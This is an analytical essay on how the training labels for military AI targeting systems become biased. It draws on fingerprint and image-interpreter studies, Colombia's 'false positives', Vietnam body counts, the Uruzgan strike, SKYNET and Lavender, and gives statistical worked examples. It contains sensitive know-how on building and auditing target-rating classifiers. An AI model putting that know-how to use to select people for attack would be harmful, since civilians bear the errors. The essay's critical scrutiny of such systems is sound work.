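| Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner declares the match again | Another examiner declares the match |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |

Much of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners came from individual examiners being inconsistent. When comparing prints from different people, examiners contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted one another. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", and they were concentrated on images on which examiners also disagreed with one another. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of this variation to borderline evidence that examiners had to fit into fixed categories. If a drone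 crew and a group of military lawyers labelled the same frames differently, an auditor would need to know how often members of each group contradict their own labels before attributing the difference to loyalty or fear. Blind relabelling might measure this.

The examiners repeated their mistakes less often than their correct decisions. They repeated only 30% of the 226 exclusions that wrongly ruled out a true match, and none of the four false matches that the researchers retested. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19% of the wrong exclusions, so a second examiner catches more errors than the same examiner looking again.

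This result is encouraging for any project that can label everything twice. But the researchers had deliberately removed context that might bias an examiner, such as information about a suspect. A labeler who wrongly assumes that men on motorcycles are fighters could easily repeat the error seven months later, and a second labeler who shares the assumption could easily make it too.

### Military image interpreters

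*Research on Human Factors in Image Interpreter Systems*, a US Army paper from about 1960 in the volume *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)*, describes a test of 17 enlisted men who were about to finish a photo interpretation course. They searched Korean War photographs containing at least 65 targets. On average, each man correctly identified about 19 targets and made about 43 wrong identifications, mostly by mistaking natural formations for targets. A group of ten officers found about as many real targets with half as many mistakes.

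The researchers then took three of the better enlisted men and counted only the answers that at least two of them had given independently. Accuracy rose to 85%, and the three also found slightly more of the targets. The men had rarely reported the same false targets, so this is good evidence that voting can remove soldiers' individual mistakes.

*Human Factors Studies in Image Interpretation* (Martinek and Sadacca, 1961) reports a test in which 109 newly trained interpreters looked for 14 vehicles in a North Korean convoy. After half an hour, they had made an average of 8.4 correct identifications and 8.3 wrong ones. Accuracy was 54% in the first 15 minutes and 34% in the next 15. In the experiments on anger, extra time let people correct their answers, but these interpreters used it mostly to add identifications, most of them wrong. A supervisor who tells an analyst to keep looking at a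 quiet village may get false positives for the same reason.

Even here, the answer key rested partly on expert opinion. For the Korean photographs, the researchers combined historical records, where they had them, with the readings of experienced interpreters. They didn't score the few objects on which those interpreters couldn't agree, so the results exclude some of the objects that were hardest to judge.

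In *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation* (1966), Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca had pairs of trainees check each other's work on photographs of army exercises, and compared four ways of combining each pair's opinions into one report.

| What went into the report | Identifications that were right | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the checker decided, without discussion | 84% | 65% |
| Only what both men agreed on, without discussion | 92% | 57% |
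| Whatever the checker decided, after discussion | 84% | 67% |
| Only what both men agreed on, after discussion | 88% | 65% |

Like a stricter criterion, requiring agreement reduces wrong identifications but increases missed targets. Discussion recovered most of the missed targets but modestly reduced accuracy. If the photographs had contained 100 targets, a checker who made the final decision alone would have found 65 and made about 12 wrong identifications, while two men who had to agree after talking would have found the same number and made about nine wrong identifications.

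The interpreters were also mediocre judges of their own work. Their confidence in an identification correlated at 0.41 with whether it was right, and their confidence that they had found everything in a photograph correlated at only 0.12 with whether they had. An army that sought second opinions only on low-confidence labels would miss many errors.

Doten and colleagues used enlisted men in their first two experiments and officers in the third, and never mixed the two in one team. Their results therefore can't show whether a private would have kept arguing with a captain, or whether agreement between them would have been informative once the private gave in.

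More recent figures come with less detail. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time in tests, compared with about 60% for Maven, the US military's system for finding targets in images. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early version of the algorithm, a week after combat trials began, was about 80% accurate in recognising people, vehicles and types of building. The objects and conditions may have differed, so the lower figure need not mean that the program got worse, and either figure is weak evidence about models of late 2026. These percentages also do not distinguish missed tanks from tractors labelled as tanks.

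All these tests concern descriptive labels, mostly for vehicles and equipment. None had soldiers and outsiders label the same images, so they can't show how much being a soldier affects the labels a person chooses.

### Why medicine is the easier case

When doctors disagree, they can often find out who was right. A laboratory can test a mole after a surgeon removes it, and consultants can compare their judgments with whether an intensive-care patient survived. These checks are imperfect. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* notes that in dermatology, even specialists who examine tissue under a microscope reach only moderate agreement. *The problem with the 'truth'* reports that scans, surgical findings and tissue samples often diverge in endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. But a hospital can at least compare several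 kinds of evidence about the same patient. For most men in drone footage, a developer has only the footage and what one side believed about them, and operational records include outcomes only for people on whom someone chose to act.

Doctors also rarely have a side, since a missed melanoma and a needless operation both harm the patient they are trying to help. The Glasgow consultants shared that aim, yet their labels led to very different classifiers. Annotators in one army have more to fear from a missed fighter than from a false positive, so they may all lean towards labelling people as fighters. Their kappa could therefore be higher than the consultants' even if their labels were less accurate.

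## Wartime records written by forces with a stake in the count

The doctors and photo interpreters in those studies had little to gain from one answer over another, but soldiers who report a killing often have a stake in how they describe the dead, because the report may earn them leave, money or promotion. A developer looking for past examples of "enemy" would find records like those below, though nobody wrote them to label data for a machine.

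### Colombia's "false positives"

In Colombia, "false positives" are civilians whom soldiers killed and then reported as guerrillas killed in combat. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement, counts 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). Its best-known earlier figure, 6,402, covers only 2002 to 2008. Some of these cases are more certain than others. El País' *De 2.374 falsos positivos determinados por la JEP* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the tribunal had formally determined 2,374 victims and fully identified 1,956 of them. The tribunal has also warned that there may be 21,000 more cases with unidentified victims, according to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026).

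In November 2026, the tribunal held ten retired generals responsible for 2,702 of the deaths. Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that the tribunal found one of them, the former army commander Mario Montoya, had entrenched a de facto policy of treating body counts as the main sign of success.

According to Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, a secret army directive of November 2005 set rewards for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some of them received it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders and any number for ordinary guerrillas. A unit needed no prior approval for an operation and could wait until after a killing to supply the intelligence that justified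 it. There were also informal rewards. One soldier said that a killing brought 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it before important holidays.

Prosecutors concluded that the army's leadership had favoured deaths over captures. That preference affects the quality of the label as well as the victims, because a captured man can deny being a guerrilla.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether ambition drove the killings by comparing areas under commanders with more and less to gain. The army nearly tripled after 2002 and ran short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. These colonels could hope for promotion to general, the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The researchers combined the commanders' ranks with a database of killings kept by CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that draws on newspapers and on reports from the clergy and other local sources.

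| Deaths per municipality per year | Civilians reported as rebels | Rebels | Civilians' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 0.022 | 1.267 | 2% |
| 2003–2008, with strong rewards | 0.207 | 0.868 | 19% |
| 2009–2010 | 0.008 | 0.185 | 4% |

If the army had recorded all these deaths as "enemy killed", nearly one entry in five would have been false in the years of strong rewards. The real share was probably much higher, because CINEP's cautious data contain only 1,513 victims for 1988 to 2011, less than a quarter of the tribunal's figure for 2002 to 2008 alone.

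The main analysis covers 893 municipalities. Leaving out some checks on earlier and later years, it estimates

ln(1 + yₘₜ) = β_C (Iₜ × Cₘₜ) + β_J (Iₜ × Jₘ) + municipality effects + year effects + controls

where yₘₜ is the number of false-positive deaths in municipality m in year t, and Iₜ is 1 from 2003 to 2008 and 0 otherwise. Cₘₜ is the share of local brigades under colonels. Jₘ measures how weak the courts were before the rewards began, using the share of complaints about public servants that concerned judicial officials. A positive β_C means that false positives rose more in the reward years where colonels held more of the commands.

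The estimate of β_C is 0.046 (standard error 0.021) and that of β_J is 0.215 (standard error 0.050), so both kinds of municipality saw a larger rise. Weak courts had no such association with deaths of real rebels. This counts against the idea that the civilians were accidental casualties of harder fighting, because in the researchers' model weak courts would then also have been associated with more rebel deaths. It also seems unlikely that colonels were simply worse at controlling their men, because their share of commands roughly doubled after 2008, to 44%, while false positives almost disappeared.

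The study is less informative about how much of the surge the rewards caused. By its estimates, false positives would have been only about 6.5% lower if generals had commanded every brigade, and about 10% lower with the best local courts everywhere. Allowing each municipality its own trend shrinks the estimates for colonels by a third to a half. The rewards applied to the whole country, so readers have to infer their overall effect from the rise and fall in the table, and the war was changing in other ways at the same time. Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, though the tribunal's findings and soldiers' testimony also suggest that the rewards contributed to the surge.

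The soldiers knew whom they had killed, so their false reports did not result from a lenient criterion, and neither better eyesight nor a warning about bias would have improved them. The soldiers also faked evidence by putting weapons on the bodies. The press later published photographs in which a dead man's boots were on the wrong feet or his finger lay on the trigger of a gun that had never been fired.

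New annotators would have trouble correcting such a file from the pictures. An honest annotator who sees a rifle beside the body will correctly label it a rifle, and that label would then appear to confirm the army's report. A program trained on the pictures might learn little beyond how soldiers arrange a corpse. If a developer instead linked the reports to the dead men's earlier movements or phone calls, the program would be trained on the ordinary lives of civilians labelled "guerrilla", and might learn to recognise the sort of man whom soldiers found easy to lure away. Footage of the strike itself is harder to stage, which is one advantage of schemes such as Ukraine's, where drone units earn points for strikes they can document on video.

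### Body counts in Vietnam

The US military had counted bodies on a much larger scale in Vietnam. Acemoglu and colleagues cite histories reporting that officers set "production quotas" for their units and that soldiers with confirmed kills got three days at the beach. One veteran recalled the rule, "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. This rule made the label depend entirely on the killing, whereas a later treaty rule counts a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

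In 1970, the US Army's general counsel looked into whether the count of enemy dead encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement and saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. In *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) treat the war's data on attacks and American casualties as well measured but warn that the count of enemy dead was exaggerated and included civilians. The testimony explains why a unit would overcount, but it gives no error rate that a developer could use to correct the file. Units under heavier pressure probably overcounted more, so discounting every entry by the same amount wouldn't work.

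### How a hamlet got its grade

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam began in 1967, labelled places instead of people. At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A (secure) to E (insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters didn't always match actual conditions. In response, the military had advisers and their subordinates answer 169 questions from July 1969, on topics such as guerrilla activity, taxes and schools, and a computer worked out the grade.

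Dell and Querubin reconstructed the program. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and, for each group, began by treating all five classes as equally likely. It then applied Bayes' rule to each answer in turn, so that

P(class | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

An A was worth 5 points and an E was worth 1. The program averaged the points, weighting each class by its probability, and rounded to a whole number.

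In an example with invented figures, the Viet Cong collect taxes in 5% of A hamlets, 10% of Bs, 20% of Cs, 30% of Ds and 35% of Es. A "yes" to the tax question then gives an average of 2.2 points, which rounds to 2, or a D. A "no" gives 3.2, which rounds to 3, or a C. Further rules merged the 19 rounded scores into one grade. When the program combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. If there were only two groups, a hamlet with unrounded scores of 4.7 and 4.5 would get an A, while one with 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B.

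The percentages in the real tables came from a survey of field officers. The military told them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely, but the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest, so the files did not show how much the officers had disagreed about what an insecure hamlet looks like.

Planners allocating air strikes considered the final grade along with enemy movements, the safety of friendly troops and other factors. Because a difference of a hundredth of a point could change a grade, Dell and Querubin could compare about 12,000 hamlets that fell just above or just below a threshold and were otherwise alike. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas averaged 28%, and it was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than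 for those just above it. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody circulated them, falling below a threshold made no difference.

The bombing made the hamlets less secure. Going from no strikes to the average level lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points in the next quarter. Over the rest of the American war, the same increase raised the probability of a guerrilla squad in the village by 27 points. The average probability across the whole sample, including bombed hamlets, was 38%. Military records and opinion surveys from outside the grading system showed similar patterns. The estimates apply to borderline hamlets about which planners knew fairly little, since a known high-value target would have drawn bombs whatever the hamlet's grade.

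Worse security then lowered the next grade, which brought more bombing. Unlike the feedback loops described earlier, in which false labels produced more false labels, this one made a nearly arbitrary label true. Suppose a developer trained a program on these grades and tested it against the following year's. If the program marked a hamlet as insecure and the air force then bombed it, the prediction would probably count as correct. Checking the labels more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because by then guerrillas really would be living there. Only a comparison with similar hamlets that weren't bombed could reveal it.

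David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked colleagues answered the questions hastily or left them to subordinates, and inflated their answers over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin note that scores mostly fell during the years they studied. That makes steady inflation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since conditions may have worsened faster than the scores fell.

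The redesign made it hard for advisers to cheat by pushing a hamlet just over a threshold. They never saw the unrounded scores, and the probability tables were secret, so they couldn't know which answer would do it. Dell and Querubin found no suspicious cluster of hamlets on either side of the thresholds. A labelling project could likewise ask soldiers for facts and hide from them the rule that turns those facts into a verdict. Someone would still need to check the rule, since crowd workers' verdicts differed from the verdicts their factual labels implied.

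### Children, adolescents and military-age males

In February 2010, two groups of Americans labelled the same live footage and disagreed about whether it showed children. A US special forces team was searching the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, and expected to be attacked. Three vehicles were driving a few miles away. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed them for almost four hours, while image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent their own assessments. The crew reported what they thought they saw to an air controller who was with the ground commander. The commander would decide whether to attack.

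*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) traces the labels through the transcripts in Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation. The screeners reported children near the vehicles, and the crew disputed this more than once. After a long exchange between the screeners, the crew and the controller, the label changed from children to "adolescents". The controller remarked that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. Helicopters then destroyed the vehicles. Somebody reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

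McHale found that the crew had led the troops to believe the vehicles held "only armed military aged males". Air Force general Robert Otto separately concluded that poor communication had allowed adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males", according to Type Investigations (2013). The crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to the redacted official summary reported by Stars and Stripes.

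The screeners and the crew both got the most important descriptive label of the night wrong, so the record doesn't support calling the screeners good annotators and the crew bad ones. The crew identified three rifles during the flight and the screeners confirmed them, but nobody found any weapons afterwards. The crew also began to speak of "MAMs", or military-age males, after the screeners sent a message reporting a possible weapon on a "MAM", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

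Holder thinks the crew had already decided the vehicles were hostile and were looking for the weapons, men of fighting age and threatening manoeuvre that the rules of engagement required. He doesn't think they knowingly lied. They described the vehicles' drive away from the village as "flanking". When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The crew also talked at length about where the passengers might be hiding weapons.

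That last habit is worse than a low criterion because it also reduces sensitivity. If seeing a rifle raises the probability that a man is a fighter, then by Bayes' rule a long search that finds no rifle must lower it. A crew that explains every missing rifle as a hidden one ignores that evidence.

This was a single operation, and Holder warns that no comparable transcripts exist to check how typical it was. It also cannot show that a stake in the outcome caused the disagreement. The crew were keen to strike and had been listening to soldiers who expected an ambush, but they also had a different job from the screeners, which could explain the disagreement too.

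Discussion helped the retina specialists notice evidence they had overlooked, but in Uruzgan it removed a correct label. A developer with only the final message and the video would train a program to classify children as adolescents or military-age males. The full exchange, with times and names, would show that trained analysts had said "children" and that objections from people who wanted to strike had changed the label. Outsiders can see this only because the investigators preserved the transcript and the Defense Department later released it.

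"Military-age male" seems descriptive because it gives only a person's sex and apparent age, neither of which makes anyone a lawful target. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example are men of fighting age, including all 50 fighters. A program that recognised these men perfectly and flagged them all as hostile would flag 200 civilians.

The category can also hide mistakes. Type Investigations reported that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan claimed no military-age man it had killed as a target had ever turned out not to be an insurgent. The claim is hard to reconcile with Uruzgan, where, according to the military's own report, troops mistook a convoy of civilian vehicles for a Taliban force. Even where the claim held, it might only mean that nobody had checked afterward who the man was.

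### Military figures against outside counts

Acemoglu and colleagues compared Colombia's official totals with independent ones. The number of guerrillas killed kept rising between 2002 and 2007 in the defence ministry's figures, but CINEP's data show fewer rebel deaths in the reward years than before. The official figures also add up to more than 50,000 guerrillas killed, captured or demobilised in those six years, when independent estimates put their strength at about 15,000. Recruitment and double counting could explain part of the gap, but probably not enough to make the totals believable.

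This kind of check takes little effort and no access to the battlefield. It can show that a file is unreliable, but not which entries are false. To find those, someone has to match individual incidents, and in Afghanistan the numbers were disputed even for well-documented incidents.

After the Uruzgan strike, village elders named 23 dead, while the American investigators could identify only 15 or 16. The military's public statement, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010), gave the toll as "up to 23", which was consistent with both counts.

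Two inquiries examined the August 2008 strike on Azizabad. The first, summarised in Combined Joint Task Force-101's *Coalition forces complete Shindand investigation*, found that intense Taliban fire had justified the air support. American and Afghan officials still disagreed about the number of dead, so the US commander ordered a second. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that its summary called the claim that forces had broken the rules and killed as many as 90 civilians "unsubstantiated". A US general led this inquiry as well, so the dispute never went to a neutral party. After a battle in Farah province in May 2009, U.S. Central Command (2009) acknowledged civilian casualties but conceded that nobody would ever establish the precise number.

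These were notorious cases that drew generals and journalists. They can't show how often routine reports were wrong, but they suggest how a developer should treat an outside record. A record that contradicts the army's label is good reason to doubt the label, but one that doesn't mention the incident leaves the label unchecked, because outside observers miss many deaths, as CINEP seems to have done. If an independent source contradicts 200 of a thousand "enemy killed" entries, those 200 are probably errors and the other 800 are of unknown quality. Deleting the 200 would leave a cleaner file, but the remaining entries would still be unverified.

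### When the records improved

Reporting can change quickly, as it did in Colombia's Brigade XI. A colonel who ran a special unit there later confessed to 57 false positives. He said his commander had wanted the brigade to top the national list of kills, and had set targets and moved out those who missed them. Then a general took over and began to investigate the many killings on file. He dismissed the colonel from the special unit, and the brigade's reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

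If the amount of real fighting stayed the same and the later reports were honest, two-thirds of the earlier ones were false. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, the brigade may also have fought less under a commander who asked questions. The drop is still large enough that an auditor could have noticed it from the monthly totals alone.

The national figures changed as sharply after 2008, when the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government rewrote the reward directive, removed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. In CINEP's data, false-positive deaths then fell by 96%, compared with 79% for deaths of real rebels. Less fighting therefore explains only part of the improvement. Because the rewards and the monitoring changed together, we can't tell from the fall which mattered more. The smaller rise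 in places with better courts suggests that monitoring helped even while the rewards were in force.

American commanders relied more on punishment and public correction. After Uruzgan, they issued reprimands that usually end an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Such reprimands make a false positive more damaging to the person who makes it, but they may also give the next crew a reason to keep a vaguer log.

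In August 2021, a US drone destroyed a car in Kabul that commanders firmly believed was about to be used to attack the airport. After outside reports of civilian deaths, the military investigated and reversed its account. General Kenneth McKenzie told a Pentagon briefing that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and that the car probably had no connection with Islamic State. Reporters could reach a street in Kabul within hours but could seldom reach a valley in Uruzgan that quickly, so corrections like this one will be rarest where outsiders have the least access.

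A correction made at a press briefing doesn't reach a training file unless someone has kept a record of which incident each label came from. Brigade XI's reports likewise need their dates. Without them, a developer would mix reports from the years of kill targets with reports from after the general arrived, and each earlier year would contribute three times as many reports as each later one.

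## Testimony about systems that rate people as suspected militants

Lists of suspected members label people who are still alive, whereas the soldiers who wrote those reports were labelling people they had already killed. Journalists have exposed two systems, one American and one Israeli, that rate other people by how closely they resemble the people on such a list. Neither government has released the training data, so outsiders have to rely on leaked slides, anonymous officers and official denials.

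### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) were looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They had seven phones they believed belonged to such couriers, and records of the calls and movements of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. According to NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked, they trained a program on six of the couriers' phones and 100,000 random ones, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier's phone each time. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people, which was nearly harmless because couriers are so rare. At a cut-off that missed half of the couriers, the program flagged 0.18% of the other phones.

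Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% among 55 million people would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them. If Pakistan had 1,000 of the couriers SKYNET was looking for (an invented figure), the program would find 500 of them, and only one in 200 flagged phones would belong to a courier.

The analysts cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones, by adding more examples of couriers. They took phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. If the error rates are right, one in ten flagged phones would now belong to a courier. But the new examples partly reflected the analysts' idea of how a courier travels, and the program learned to flag phones that travel that way.

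Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random choice would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the program did better than chance at finding phones the agency already suspected, but those suspicions may have been wrong. One slide singles out a high-scoring phone that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan and labels him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden (The Intercept, 2015). A journalist who conducts such interviews might well have phone records that resemble a courier's.

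Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the agency had chosen a good algorithm but trained it on insufficient and unrepresentative data and tested it inadequately. He is right that the sample was too small, because if the program found three of seven couriers, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 10% to 82%. The analysts did leave each courier out of the training data in turn and test the program on that courier, so Nextgov's complaint that nobody seems to have tested it on new data goes a little too far. However, all seven couriers may have belonged to one network, which would make the test weaker.

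The journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether anyone had used the scores to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says such scores were more likely one source of intelligence among several. The figure of 99,000 is therefore an estimate of how many people the program would have flagged at one cut-off, and nobody has shown that a high score led to a strike.

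### What six officers said about Lavender

The testimony about the Israeli system is much more detailed. For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience with AI targeting. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program had learned from information about known members. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. For supposed junior fighters, the officers said they checked only that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds.

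In earlier wars, the Israeli army marked only senior commanders for killing in their homes, and an officer had to assemble the evidence against each one. After 7 October, it decided to treat every member of the groups' military wings as a target, whatever their rank. B., a senior officer, said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior fighters before the war and didn't know who they were. The list of known members probably leaned towards people Israel already had some reason to watch.

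A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected to some of the people included in the training data. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. It also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He thought this should worry even someone who believed such people deserved to be killed, because the program would learn their communication patterns and pick out other civilians with similar ones.

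The definition also changed during the war. B. said the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broad, the system marked police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them because they didn't really endanger soldiers. Another source wondered whether a former member or an unpaid helper counted as an operative.

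B. described constant pressure from superiors, who shouted "Bring us more targets". On days when nobody's rating was high enough, the officers lowered the threshold for attack. B. mentioned no rise in the share of fighters or in the harm from missing one, either of which could have justified a lower threshold. Because the number of attacks had fallen, another source added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked targets to their homes.

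Even so, B. defended the machine. He trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than somebody whose friend had died two days earlier, and everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. The experiments on anger give him some support, since they suggest that a grieving annotator may see weapons that aren't there, whereas a trained program gives the same record the same score every day. But people decided who belonged on the list and lowered the threshold. If grief or anger influenced either decision, the program would have spread the effect across the whole population.

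The accounts come from six anonymous people, and the claim about civil defence workers in the training data comes from just one of them. But they had direct experience of the system, and some defended it, which makes a joint effort to discredit it less likely.

### Learning from a list of members

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified Lavender's probable method from a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

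Because this method needs only a list of supposed members and a population of unknown status, nobody in the training data is labelled "civilian". In discussing the American drone programme, Just Security raised a related concern that governments put far more resources into identifying targets than into verifying who is a civilian.

Suppose that x stands for what the records contain about a person, such as their chat groups and how often they change phones. Let e(x) be the chance that a member with those traits is on the list. If only members are ever listed, then, as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves,

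P(listed | x) = e(x) × P(member | x)

The army wants to know P(member | x), but a program can only learn P(listed | x) from the data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, explain when the second can stand in for the first. If the listed members are a random sample of all members, e(x) is the same number, c, for everybody, and

P(listed | x) = c × P(member | x)

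The program then ranks people in the right order, even though training treated every unlisted member as a non-member. Dividing a score by c gives the probability of membership. To find c, the developer needs an estimate of the total number of members.

If Israel had tracked commanders for years and ignored junior fighters, its list was not a random sample. The figures below are invented to show what can go wrong.

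| Recorded behaviour | People | Fighters | People on the list | Score, P(listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In frequent contact with known commanders | 1,000 | 500 | 400, all fighters | 40% |
| Phone habits typical of junior fighters | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200, all fighters | 2% |
| Phone habits typical of rescue workers | 2,000 | 0 | 200, none of them fighters | 10% |

Half of the people in contact with commanders are fighters, and so are half of those with a junior fighter's phone habits. Yet the commanders' contacts score 20 times as high, because the intelligence service had listed 80% of the fighters among them and only 4% of the junior ones. Dividing the scores by c, the share of all fighters who are on the list, doesn't fix this. The list contains 600 of the 5,500 fighters, so c is about 11%, and the division gives the commanders' contacts a 367% chance of being fighters. That impossible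 figure would alert the developer, but the junior group's result of 18% looks reasonable even though the true figure is 50%.

Wrong listings do a different kind of damage. If w(x) is the chance that a non-member with traits x is on the list, then

P(listed | x) = e(x) × P(member | x) + w(x) × (1 − P(member | x))

For the rescue workers, only the last term is above zero, but it gives them five times the score of a group that is half fighters. An officer who needs more targets and lowers the cut-off from 20% to 5% would add 2,000 rescue workers and no fighters, and only 17% of the people marked would then be fighters. B. recalled that the system started to produce civil defence workers, which fits this pattern, though he attributed the change to a broader definition of "operative".

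Statisticians have tools for the first problem. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) tests whether a list could be a random sample by comparing it with artificial lists drawn at random. *PUe* (2026) proposes giving more weight to listed people who had little chance of being listed. In the example, a junior fighter would count 25 times (1/0.04) and a commander's contact 1.25 times (1/0.8). The developer seldom knows those chances and has to estimate them, which is difficult when nobody recorded why each person came under suspicion.

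All of these methods assume that everyone on the list is a member, so none of them would remove the rescue workers. The weighting might even increase the rescue workers' influence if the program misclassified them as a kind of fighter that the list under-represented.

War can also change what the traits mean. A book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, lists sharing a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses as examples of suspicious behaviour. Perhaps few civilians in Gaza changed phones or addresses often in peacetime. Once the bombing started, families fled from one address to another, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians changed phones "all the time". A program trained on peacetime records could therefore have raised the scores of displaced civilians without anyone changing the list of traits.

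Human Rights Watch describes the process as relying largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh a criticism of the method itself, which ranks people correctly if the list is sound and random, but it is a much stronger objection to using the method on this particular list. Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli authorities use "terrorist group" broadly enough to cover banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank. It found no proof that Lavender's developers used such a broad definition, but says the results would be biased if they had.

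### What the 90% check measured

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of them. The exact size of the sample isn't public. If it was 300, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

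1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The true figure would then lie between about 87% and 93%, and a list of 37,000 people would contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors. As a sample, this was perfectly adequate.

Abraham's article is less clear about what the checkers counted as correct. It first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the other 10% as people who weren't in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and ran its police and civil defence, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers confirmed 270 of 300 people, but 60 of the 270 had only civilian jobs under Hamas, the accuracy in identifying fighters would be 70%. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain 11,100 errors instead of 3,700. This could happen without the checkers misreading any files, if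 they used the same loose definition as the team that trained the program.

The result also applies only to the threshold used during the check. If 90% of the first 10,000 people marked were fighters, and a lower threshold later added 27,000 people, half of them fighters, the whole list would be 61% accurate. An army that changes its threshold whenever it runs short of targets would need a new check each time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

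Checking files may miss some mistakes. B. said that most of Lavender's errors occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker could correctly confirm from the original owner's file that he belonged to Hamas, and the bomb would still fall on whoever now carried the phone. Checking that the person was male would not catch the error if the new carrier was also male.

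### The army's account

The army rejects most of this. On the day the story appeared, it said it doesn't use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024), and its spokesperson told Abraham that no kill list existed. A longer statement by the Israeli military (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under the army's rules, an analyst must examine the evidence on each person independently, and an authorised officer must approve the result. A commander then assesses the expected harm to civilians from each strike individually before deciding whether to carry it out.

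Both accounts could be partly true, because the army mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Someone may have counted a 20-second check of a man's voice as the independent examination. The army may also use the name "Lavender" for a database and call the tool that produces the ratings something else.

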